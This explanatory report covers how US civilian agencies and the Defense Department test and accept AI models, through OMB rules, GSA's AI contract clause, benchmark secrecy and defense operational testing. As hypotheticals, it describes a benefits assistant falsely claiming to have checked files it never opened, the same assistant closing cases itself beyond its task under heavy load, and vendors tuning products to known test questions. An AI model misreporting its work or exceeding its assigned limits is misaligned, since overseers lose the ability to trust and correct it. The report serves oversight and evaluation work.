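# How governments test AI models before using them: accuracy, security, honesty, goal robustness and oversight

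## What it means for a government to accept an AI model

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) models and use them in benefits offices, veterans' hospitals, law enforcement and the armed forces. An AI model is a program that learned its behavior from data, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Before staff rely on a model, the government usually checks it through contract terms, a security review, a written assessment of likely effects, tests, or some mix of these. Acceptance testing is the set of checks a buyer makes to decide whether a delivered system meets the agreed requirements and may be used.

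A government that accepts an AI model is a deployer, the organization that puts an AI system to use, rather than the developer that trained the model or the vendor that sold it. Deployers have checked software for accuracy and security for decades. AI models raise further questions because a model can give a correct answer but a false account of how it reached it, or do its job in testing but behave differently in use. It is much less clear whether any government checks for these problems.

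### The scale of government use

US civilian agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 in the inventory that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Estimates of growth since 2024 vary with the baseline. GovExec calculates a 105% rise from 1,757 uses, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise, and its percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. Some of the growth comes from changed reporting requirements, which a NASA spokeswoman gave as the reason the agency's entries rose from 18 to 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025,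 per OMB*.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how widely AI is used, since one entry may represent a chatbot that a whole department uses. According to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop, more than three quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Agencies also usually buy their AI. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed the origin.

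The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon opened its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and it now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported an official's estimate that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title. The two figures are inconsistent unless use jumped within days, but both are more than half of the department's personnel.

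Agencies labeled 445 entries, 12.3% of the civilian inventory, as high-impact AI, the US term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the information about risk measures that OMB requires. An agency that left a field blank may still have run a test, but an outsider cannot find out.

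### Acceptance in an ordinary purchase

Suppose an agency orders a payroll program under a contract that specifies the correct net pay for each salary and tax code. Testers run agreed cases on the delivered version and report defects, the vendor fixes them, and the testers rerun the cases. Then someone signs, and in US law that signature is the acceptance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 46.1* (2026) defines acceptance as the act by which an authorized representative takes ownership of supplies for the government or approves services rendered. Acceptance can also be conditional, when goods fall short and the contractor must correct them by a set date.

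Under *Subpart 46.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, when the government accepts goods or services, it acknowledges that they conform to the contract's quality and quantity requirements. It ordinarily finishes its quality checks first. A program that meets all the requirements is therefore acceptable even if the payroll staff hate it. Similarly, a model that misreports its own work can fully conform to a contract that has no requirement about honesty.

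Armed forces add an operational test, in which representative users try the complete system in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the Air Force's traditional sequence. Engineers first verify that the system meets its technical specifications, and if it later fails with its users, it goes back to the engineers. Testing ends when the system reaches full operational capability.

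### What a general-purpose model changes

A payroll program has one right answer for each input, and the contract can state the rule behind it. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, takes in any text and returns text. Nobody can list the right output for every letter the public might send, so the buyer specifies a result ("drafts follow the eligibility rules") and tests a sample. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* files drawn at random from the real caseload, its true error rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. For 500 files without a mistake, that is 0.6%, or up to 600 wrong drafts in a caseload of 100,000. This bound doesn't hold once the caseload no longer resembles the sample.

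Outputs also vary between runs. A language model builds its text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from weighted options, so two runs on the same file can end in different decisions. If a file produces a wrong draft one time in ten, a tester who runs it once will probably miss the fault, and even ten runs have only about a 65% chance of revealing it.

Vendors often change a model after a government has accepted it. The notes that come with an ordinary software patch usually identify which functions the buyer should retest, but retraining a model can change any part of its behavior. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the OMB memorandum that governs civilian purchases, encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old version if the new one falls short. It requires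 only that agencies keep the right to continue monitoring and evaluating the model.

The National Academies committee concluded that test processes that had served the Air Force for 70 years don't work for AI. It said models in the field are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data, and it wanted testing to continue as long as a model is in service. The committee's main example was a model that mislabels an object in an image. Language models can make a wider range of errors, so the case for retesting is, if anything, stronger now than in 2023.

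### Model, system and deployment

"The model passed" can refer to an AI model, an AI system or a deployment. OMB's companion memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, defines an AI model as an information-system component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system is the whole application or tool that runs on such techniques. A deployment is a system in use in a particular place, with its own users, cases and purpose.

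A hypothetical federal agency buys an assistant to help decide who qualifies for housing support. The assistant reads each applicant's file and drafts a decision, which a caseworker signs or changes. (Real agencies use AI for related work; according to Brookings, 17 of the Social Security Administration's reported uses, just over half, support service delivery and benefits processing.) The model inside the assistant may score very well on an administrative law exam, but the assistant also includes the vendor's standing instructions, a search tool that fetches documents and a letter template. If the search tool fetches last year's income table, even a good model will draft wrong decisions. The assistant may also work well at headquarters, where forms are typed and caseworkers are experienced, but badly in a field office where forms are handwritten and half the staff are temporary.

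OMB allows for this in its definition of a "significant modification", which covers changes to the AI or to "the conditions or context in which it is used" that make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency can therefore invalidate its own test results by using the same software in a new context.

### Four acts that pass for approval

When officials announce that the government has "approved" a model, they may mean any of four acts, which different people perform for different reasons.

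| Act | Who performs it | Question | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vendor | Contracting officials, with specialists from across the agency | Which offer best meets the requirements? | The award of the contract |
| Authorizing a system on security grounds | A senior agency official | Is the security risk of running it acceptable? | Operation of the system |
| Testing for the intended use | The office that will rely on the system; in defense, often a test organization | Does it do this job, here, well enough? | That use, though not other uses of the same model |
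| Testing a model before public release | The developer, sometimes with a national AI institute | What dangers would release bring? | The release or its timing, if the developer acts on the result |

National AI institutes, such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom, are government bodies that study and test advanced models. Their pre-release tests take place before any benefits agency has given the model a job, so they can show little about how well it would do that job.

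Security authorization is the step that outsiders most easily mistake for other forms of acceptance. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon put an OpenAI product on its list of tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. The listing means that staff may use the tool with unclassified material, but it does not establish that the tool can, for example, draft a sound supply plan. According to an official whom Harper cites, defense staff have also used GenAI.mil to build 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. Approving the platform as a whole cannot establish whether any one of those agents does its job. For civilian agencies, OMB states explicitly that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process from authorizing the information system, and that neither replaces the other.

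### The benefits assistant, from solicitation to daily use

The housing agency first assembles a team from its legal, privacy, security and program offices. The team lists the risks and makes an initial determination of whether the assistant is high-impact, which matters because M-25-21 requires tests and assessments only for high-impact uses. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions on benefits, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing, most obviously by arguing that the caseworker decides. Agencies had rebutted it for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's policy, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. The rebuttal looks weak for the housing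 assistant, since a caseworker who receives a finished draft starts from the assistant's conclusion.

Suppose the agency accepts the label. Its staff watch vendors demonstrate their products on realistic files, then publish a solicitation, the document that invites offers. It contains a statement of objectives, discloses that the use is high-impact and lists the documentation that the winner must supply. OMB requires the agency to test the proposed products before the award "to the greatest extent practicable", so the agency runs each one on 300 closed cases whose correct outcome it knows. The contract gives the agency the right to keep testing with an independent test set, made up of cases that the vendor cannot see and so cannot have fitted the product to. A quality assurance surveillance plan sets out what the agency will measure once the work begins.

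When the vendor delivers the model, an official signs to confirm that the vendor has met its obligations. The model stays on the vendor's servers, so the agency is approving a service rather than taking ownership of anything. Before the assistant can handle live claims, a senior official must issue an authorization to operate, the formal decision to accept the security risk of running the system. The agency must also carry out pre-deployment testing that reflects real-world outcomes; if it has no access to the model itself, its testers can send queries and study the responses. Finally, it must complete an AI impact assessment, which covers the expected benefit, the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a timetable for reassessment. A reviewer who took no part in the development adds comments, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

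The agency's chief AI officer can certify a small, short pilot that doesn't follow all the required practices, or waive a requirement in writing on the grounds that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

Once the assistant is in daily use, caseworkers receive training, the agency monitors results, and applicants can ask for a human review or appeal. Some months later, the vendor ships a new version of the model. Someone then has to repeat the test with the same 300 cases or, preferably, 300 new ones. Whether anyone does depends on the surveillance plan and the reassessment timetable. If the use no longer complies with the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop it.

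### Four properties that can fail separately

An agency can complete all of this paperwork without deciding what its 300 cases measure. They probably measure accuracy, which is how often a system's outputs are correct. Testers compare each draft with the known outcome, ideally counting wrongful denials separately from wrongful approvals, because a wrongful denial can leave a family without a home, while a wrongful approval loses the agency money. The assistant could fail on accuracy alone, for example by misreading the income rules for self-employed applicants while truthfully stating which documents it used, sticking to its task and leaving the caseworker time to spot the mistake.

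A model is honest if its statements match what it internally represents as true, including statements about its own actions. For example, the assistant might draft the right decision but claim to have checked the applicant's bank statements when it never opened them. A test that scores only decisions would miss the false claim. But the caseworker relies on that claim when choosing what to recheck, so nobody will look at the bank statements even when they matter. Comparing the assistant's claims with the system's log of opened files would expose the false claim but not prove dishonesty, because the model might have lost track of what it had read. Distinguishing a lie from an error takes evidence about the model's internal state, which the log does not contain.

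A model has goal robustness if it keeps pursuing its assigned task, within the limits set for it, in conditions unlike those of its training and testing. The housing assistant's task is to draft decisions and leave the closing of cases to staff. The queue is short during the trial, but then a factory shuts, applications triple, and the assistant starts closing incomplete applications itself, which shrinks the queue. Its drafts are still correct, it records each closure truthfully, and a supervisor who notices can switch it off, but it is now competently doing the wrong task. Misreading an unfamiliar form would instead be a loss of accuracy, because the assistant would still be pursuing the task it was given. Testing on more files like those in the trial would not reveal the wrong goal, because drafting well and keeping the queue short went together under trial conditions.

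Human oversight is people's practical ability to understand, correct, interrupt and answer for what an AI system does. Requiring a person to sign off on its work doesn't guarantee that ability. A caseworker who must sign 200 of an AI assistant's drafts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little for a real review. Even if the assistant is accurate, honest and on task, the agency would have no way to catch it if that changed. Understaffing alone can cause this, even if the model doesn't change. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

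## What US civilian agencies must check: vendor documents and the government's own tests

A government can judge a model from the vendor's documents or from its own tests. The main vendor document is usually the system card, a developer's published account of a model's training, test results, known risks and safeguards. It can include information a buyer would struggle to find alone, such as where the training data came from or which faults appeared in internal tests. But the vendor chooses the tests and wants to make the sale, and no vendor will have tested its model on the housing agency's closed cases. The agency can run that test itself if it has the staff and the contract gives it access.

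Civilian agencies work under two OMB memoranda from April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Since October 19, 2026, many of their contracts have also had to include a clause written by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The memoranda require agencies to test some AI but don't guarantee them the access they need to do so. The GSA clause gives them much of that access, without requiring anyone to use it.

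### What the OMB memoranda require

M-25-21 labels AI high-impact only if a decision that rests principally on its output has a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on something OMB lists. The list covers civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to housing, education, credit, jobs and similar programs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets, which include classified information.

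Seven minimum practices apply to high-impact uses. The right-hand column of the table gives the evidence that each is likely to produce.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan for the risks | The agency's own queries, or results the vendor obtains on the agency's data |
| AI impact assessment | Document purpose, data, effects, costs and who accepts the risk | Vendor documents on the model and its data; the agency's analysis of the rest |
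| Ongoing monitoring | Look for declining performance and adverse effects, including after changes | The agency's records and periodic human review |
| Training | Make sure operators can interpret the output and act on it | The agency's training records |
| Human oversight | Provide for intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable | A description of the arrangement |
| Remedies | Offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Appeals and their outcomes |
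| Feedback | Consult users and the public, where appropriate | Comments received |

M-25-21 sets no pass mark for any of these practices. It does not specify how many cases to test or what error rate is tolerable, so an agency can record a completed test whether it tries ten files or ten thousand. It does not name honesty or goal robustness as things to test. A separate practice requires agencies to provide human oversight, but they need not measure whether it works.

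Agencies may query a model themselves or give evaluation data to the vendor, which runs the test and returns the results. The second option saves work, but the vendor is then testing its own product, and the data is no longer an independent test set once the vendor has seen it.

Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices for their high-impact uses. A chief AI officer who waives a practice must track the waiver, and the agency must publish a summary of it with the justification. Outsiders should therefore be able to learn that an agency skipped a test, but they have no matching right to see the results of the tests it ran.

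M-25-22 turns some of these duties into contract terms. It applies to solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memorandum, and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. Vendors need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its nonpublic data. Contracts must protect the agency from vendor lock-in, and contracts for high-impact uses must let the agency carry out the minimum practices. OMB left the wording to each agency, so a small agency with little bargaining power could end up with much weaker testing rights than a large one.

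### What agencies have recorded so far

The best public evidence on compliance is still the 2025 inventory, in which more than 85% of the deployed high-impact entries had gaps. That figure describes agencies a few months before the April 2026 deadline. It indicates how much they still had to do, or at least to document, but not whether they missed the deadline.

The labels may matter more. For every four uses that agencies labeled high-impact, they rebutted the presumption that about one other was high-impact, which exempted it from the minimum practices. Most uses in the inventory aren't labeled high-impact. Many of these are surely harmless, but they can include general chatbots that thousands of employees rely on. Whether an agency can test one of these chatbots depends on its contract, so GSA's clause matters well beyond high-impact uses.

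### How GSA's clause took shape

GSA sets up standing contracts that other agencies order from, so a clause in those contracts can apply to much of the government at once. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, its main catalog of commercial goods and services. The clause doesn't automatically apply to contracts that agencies negotiate outside GSA's system.

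The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is usually called the March draft. It covered contracts for any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", as well as AI that a contractor only used while doing the work. The contractor was responsible for every company that supplied or operated the AI, even if that company had signed nothing.

In June GSA published a revised draft for comment, with an August 3 deadline, in GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It confined the clause to large language models (LLMs) that process government data. It also exempted models embedded in common commercial products, or incidental to what the agency was buying, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The obligations still ran down the whole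 supply chain, however, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out. They reached developers and integrators who might have no contract with the government. (An integrator builds a product around somebody else's model.)

More than 75 comments followed over the summer. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed GSA's decision to leave intellectual property with contractors but called the obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, so its developer may not know that a contractor has sold it to an agency.

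GSA announced the final version on September 28 as a class deviation, an authorized departure from its standing acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts. Formal rulemaking is to follow, but a deviation takes effect without it. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it from October 19. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that they may also choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule contracts on November 6.

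According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an agentic system or a similar tool in which the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The clause now expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, but it doesn't apply when contractors use an LLM only in their own internal systems. It also doesn't cover other kinds of AI, so an agency would have to negotiate its own right to test a face-matching system or a statistical score that flags benefit claims for fraud, even though either can be high-impact under M-25-21.

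GSA softened many of the contractor's duties between March and September but strengthened its own power to stop using a model. The June rule on costs in the table below comes from Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities generally | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLM products the government buys |
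| Contractor's responsibility for its suppliers | Full responsibility for their adherence | Due diligence | Best efforts to vet subcontractors |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays, up to a cap the contracting officer sets | Contractor pays, up to 25% of the affected order |

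### The right to test, and the documents beside it

Under the March draft, the government could run automated assessments of the AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The contractor had to supply the tools and interfaces for running the benchmarks. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final clause keeps the government's right but requires only the contractor's best efforts to provide the tools. Zava advises private buyers to copy parts of the clause.

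The test applies to the system as deployed and configured for government users. Without that wording, a vendor could satisfy the clause by offering access to the model alone instead of the whole assistant. Zava recommends trying the test route during the pilot, since a demonstration on a separate connection reveals little about the service people will use.

The clause lists bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" as subjects for assessment, then adds "other factors determined by the Government". The list doesn't include goal robustness or a model's honesty about its own work, but the last item is broad enough to cover both. An agency could, for example, flood the assistant with simulated applications and see whether it starts closing cases by itself. The agency would have to design and build that test, though GSA has an agreement with CAISI, which might supply some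 expertise.

The government could also choose not to test at all. It "reserves the right" to run assessments, and Will and Zava mention no minimum number of tests or required score in their accounts of the final clause. M-25-21 still requires pre-deployment testing for high-impact uses, and the clause gives the agency a practical way to do it. For other uses, an agency can sign a contract with full testing rights, never run a test, and still comply with both OMB's and GSA's rules.

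An agency that does no testing of its own depends on the vendor's documents. In the March draft, GSA listed what contractors would hand over on request, including system cards or their equivalent, performance metrics, known biases and limitations, "truthfulness concerns" and whatever else the agency needed for its M-25-21 impact assessment. But the contractor would have to provide only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If the developer had never measured how often its model misreads income rules, the contractor would have no figure to hand over and no duty to produce one. The impact assessment could then look complete while resting mostly on tests that the developer designed for other customers.

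GSA's final clause still requires contractors to supply documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA cut the list of principles itself (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). An agency that knows the vendor's testing methods can aim its own tests at what the vendor left out.

### Acceptance after the signature

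Under GSA's clause, acceptance is more like a continuing condition than the one-time step it is in an ordinary purchase. The contractor must report certain changes and should make a successor model available before replacing the current one, and the government can stop doing business with the contractor at any time.

The contractor must give notice within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. This applies even if the model's name stays the same. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what negative effects it found. This is the closest US civilian rules come to requiring vendors to report problems with a model's behavior without being asked.

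The seven days run from the moment the contractor identifies the problem, so the notice is not advance warning, as Zava observes. Suppose the housing contractor changes the assistant's standing instructions on February 1, finds on February 15 that the assistant now misstates the income rules more often, and sends a notice on February 22. The contractor has met its deadline, but caseworkers have relied on the changed assistant's drafts for three weeks. A contractor that never checks may never identify a problem, so the duty mostly affects those that test carefully. Only the agency's own repeated tests would catch a change that the contractor overlooked or judged immaterial.

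When a contractor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor, with its documentation, while the old model is still running. The minimum overlap is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor instead has five business days to pass on that company's notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. This exception probably covers a large share of purchases, since many contractors sell products built on a model they don't control.

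Under the final clause, the government can suspend use of the LLM at any time, and there no longer need to be unresolved performance issues. If it terminates an order for cause, it can recover decommissioning costs up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. In the March draft, contractors owed these costs only if a model failed the unbiased AI principles, so a contractor whose model got eligibility wrong would not have owed them under the same provision. An office that has cut staff because the assistant drafts its decisions may find it very hard to suspend use.

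### A model replaced in mid-contract

According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Suppose the housing assistant runs on Sonnet 4.5, and the agency bought the assistant from an integrator under a contract that already includes GSA's clause.

The integrator has five business days to pass on the notice, so the agency hears by October 7, 54 days before the old model shuts down on Monday, November 30. The integrator must connect the new model to the search tool, adjust the standing instructions and check that nothing breaks, and it has a test version ready on October 26. A full 30-day evaluation would end on November 25, the day before Thanksgiving, leaving one ordinary working day before the shutdown. If the integrator needed three more weeks, the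 agency would have 14 days to test, and the integrator might still comply with the clause because Anthropic set the shutdown date.

The agency runs its 300 closed cases through both versions. The old model gets 285 right and the new one 279, a fall from 95% to 93%. Both fail on the same nine cases. The new model fails on 12 that the old one handled correctly, and it corrects six of the old one's mistakes. Only those 18 cases help show which model is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur by chance about 24% of the time, so the agency can't tell whether the new model is worse. It would need about 1,200 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point fall at the usual 5% significance level, if the models disagreed as often as they do here.

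Assembling 1,200 closed cases with reliable outcomes is slow, even though running them through two models is quick, so an agency that starts on October 7 will probably not finish in time. Zava writes that without its own test suite, an organization can only wait out the evaluation window. The testing software may also be shut down. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of its own evaluation dashboard for the same date, November 30, so an agency that had built its tests there would have had to move them during the weeks it needed them.

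The agency should also read the 12 new failures. If nine are wrongful denials, the drop is more serious than it looks from the total, and the integrator may be able to correct the problem by rewriting an instruction. The agency would then test again on new cases, because the integrator could have tailored the fix to the old ones.

If the fix fails, the agency can't do what OMB encourages and go back to the earlier version once the developer has switched that version off. It can accept the weaker model and check its work more closely, ask the integrator for a different developer's model and start over, or suspend the assistant and have caseworkers draft by hand. An open-weight model would avoid this problem, since the integrator could keep running the same version for as long as it maintained the hardware. With other models, the right to test a successor gives the agency advance warning but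 doesn't let it block the change.

### Should the government keep its benchmarks secret?

In March GSA proposed that its benchmarks, test data and methods would count as government data, and that it would be "under no obligation to disclose" them. According to Jenner & Block, the June draft still let the government test unannounced and without revealing its methods in advance, but required it to reveal them if it cited biased AI as the ground for an adverse action. An agency that suspended a model over poor accuracy would apparently not have had to reveal them. The October and November accounts of the final clause by Will and Zava describe the right to test but do not mention disclosure, so it is unclear whether GSA kept the June requirement.

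A contractor that fails a test it cannot see cannot tell whether the model, its own configuration or the answer key is at fault. Answer keys do contain mistakes. If 30 of 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 97%, and it will fail if the pass mark is 98%. When many outsiders can examine a benchmark, somebody usually finds such errors. An integrator is even worse off, because it may lose an order over the behavior of a model it can't retrain. BSA, a software industry association, made a related argument about the whole June draft. It wanted GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers, because companies that only provide a service built on a commercial model would probably be unable to comply.

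Most of the published criticism concerns what the government tests for, which secrecy makes harder to determine. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the unbiased AI principles with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for that, but still some. If officials choose an undefined standard and an undisclosed test for it, a court or an inspector general would struggle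 to tell whether they rejected a vendor fairly or for political reasons.

The reasons for keeping test questions secret apply to any independent test set. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can enter a model's training data, by design or by accident, and the score then partly measures memory. A vendor could also adjust the assistant to do well on the known questions without changing the rest of its behavior. Zava likewise advises private buyers to keep control of both the test cases and the method of judging results. Unannounced tests add some protection, because the vendor can't prepare a special configuration for them.

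Test questions are hard to keep secret because they pass through the vendor's servers every time the government runs a benchmark on a commercial service. The March draft addressed this indirectly by treating benchmarks as government data. Contractors could not train models on that data, and their staff could look at it only when strictly necessary, with each access logged. The final clause also protects "government usage context", defined as records that result from the government's use of the LLM and reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. An essay in Lawfare had criticized the June draft for using the phrase without defining it. A log of test questions would seem to fit the new definition, since it reveals the government's concerns. These protections depend on the contractor's compliance, which an agency can't easily observe.

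Concern about contamination justifies hiding only the live questions. Contractors need to know what the test measures, how the government scores it and what score counts as failure so they can build a compliant product. GSA could publish those criteria with some retired questions as examples, and let an independent reviewer check the answer key whenever a result costs a contractor money. The June draft did part of this, but only for findings of bias.

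People are already arguing about the testing power, but no agency is known to have used it. Will's report on the final clause mentions no published benchmark, and Zava, writing on November 27, describes how a buyer might use the testing right without citing an agency that has done so. The clause had been mandatory for less than seven weeks by early December 2026, and an agency that tests unannounced may have no reason to publicize the result. Some agencies may already have run assessments, but no public score shows that any model has passed or failed one.

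## Defense testing of mission performance

The armed forces tested equipment in the field long before civilian agencies began buying AI, and their procedures are far more detailed than OMB's two memoranda. Defense testers mainly want to find out whether troops can carry out a mission with a system. Troops may be unable to do so even if the system meets every requirement in its contract. In December 2024 the Defense Department adapted this approach to AI in a manual. The manual suits software that labels vehicles in drone video, but it excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and therefore all the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

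### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. Test teams check the system against its technical specifications and look for faults that would cost more to fix later. Operational testing, the trial with representative users, usually comes afterwards and is run by a separate organization, the service's operational test agency.

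Suppose the Army buys software that labels vehicles in drone video as tanks, trucks or ambulances. In developmental testing, engineers run it on stored video, count the correct labels and check that it works on the drone's processor. In operational testing, a drone unit uses it over a training area with decoys, smoke and radio jamming, and testers record whether the unit finds the tanks in time. Software that did well in developmental testing could still fail here, for example by raising so many alerts that operators stop reading them.

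US operational testers judge up to four qualities. Lethality matters only for weapons.

| Quality | What testers judge | A question for the drone software |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whether typical troops can accomplish the mission with the system | Does the unit find the tanks before they move? |
| Suitability | Whether troops can keep the system in use, given its reliability, upkeep and training needs | Can an ordinary operator restart it in the field? |
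| Survivability | Whether the system can avoid or withstand attack | Does it still work when the enemy jams the video link? |
| Lethality | Whether a weapon does the intended damage to its target | Does a missile aimed with the software's help destroy the tank? |

All four depend on people and surroundings as well as the machine, so an accuracy score is not enough to assess them. A mediocre model may be effective if its operators know when to ignore it.

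### Four datasets, one of them hidden from the developer

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire tests measure survivability and lethality under realistic attack. The program starts with a plan that divides its data into four sets.

The developer trains the model on the training set, which testers may not use to judge operational performance. The developer then uses the validation set, drawn from the same population, to monitor learning and adjust the settings that control it. Once learning is complete, developers and testers both evaluate the model on the same test set.

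The independent test set, which the developer never sees, shares no items with the other three sets. It has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and mix familiar examples with some unlike the training data. If the Army's developer trained on desert video, the independent set might include snow, a smeared lens and trucks under netting. A model that scored 97% on the shared test set and 81% on the independent one would have relied too much on patterns specific to the desert video. Testers should also enlarge the independent set over time, because a fixed set would gradually stop resembling the battlefield.

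The defense manual requires operational testers to withhold their evaluation data from the vendor, working with a "trusted agent" who helps maintain the datasets. OMB, by contrast, lets civilian agencies share their evaluation data with the vendor.

Defense testers should also seek much deeper access to the product than GSA's clause gives civilian agencies. They work with the program manager to write contract terms that give them the developer's training data, training methods and models, including the trained parameters. A contractor that builds an image model for the Army might well agree to these terms, but the developer of a leading commercial language model would probably refuse, because the parameters are its most valuable asset.

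### Testing the model, then the whole system

Under the Department of Defense manual, tests of the model alone "may include" several kinds of measurement, such as accuracy, precision (the share of the model's alerts that are right) and recall (the share of real targets it finds). The tests the manual lists for the model inside the complete system are mandatory.

Suppose a test includes 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are tanks. The software flags 60 vehicles as tanks and is right about 45 of them. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Its accuracy in telling tanks from other vehicles is 98%, but software that never flagged anything would score 95%, so an accuracy requirement alone would be nearly useless here.

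Testers then examine how the model interacts with the other components, the operators and the system as a whole. They run it on the planned hardware, partly because engineers often compress a model to fit a small processor, which can change its outputs. They also evaluate the consequences of errors, because mistaking an ambulance for a tank could kill people, while mistaking a truck for a tank may only waste a minute.

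Testers must also characterize emergent behavior, which the manual defines as unexpected, unprogrammed patterns or actions that arise when components interact. Suppose the drone's route planner favors places where the labeling software assigns labels with high confidence. Vehicles are easiest to label on open roads, so the drone gradually stops flying over forests, where the tanks are. Testing each component separately would find nothing wrong, because both work as designed. The manual requires testers to document such behavior but sets no threshold at which it should block acceptance.

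The department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are also evaluation criteria. In outline, they are:

- **Responsible:** people exercise judgment over the system and remain accountable for it.
- **Equitable:** the system is fair and unbiased.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff can understand and audit how it was developed and how it works.
- **Reliable:** it is safe, secure and effective within defined uses.
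- **Governable:** it does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or shut down if it misbehaves.

"Governable" is the easiest principle to test by experiment. Testers could make the drone software misbehave during a flight and time how long the operator takes to notice and switch it off. "Responsible" describes people more than software, so testers would have to study the unit's procedures. The manual leaves the specifics to a separate toolkit. It requires only that the principles inform the judgment of effectiveness and suitability, so a system could do poorly on one principle and still get a favorable report.

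Some of the manual's other measures come closer to testing goal robustness and human oversight than anything in OMB's memoranda. Testers count how often a system performs unintended tasks. They also assess whether users can predict what the system will do outside its expected limits, and whether users recognize and react to unexpected behavior. The manual's operational measures do not include whether a system truthfully reports its own actions. This omission would matter a great deal for an assistant that summarizes what it did overnight, though it hardly matters for software that labels tanks.

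### Language models and agents fall outside the manual

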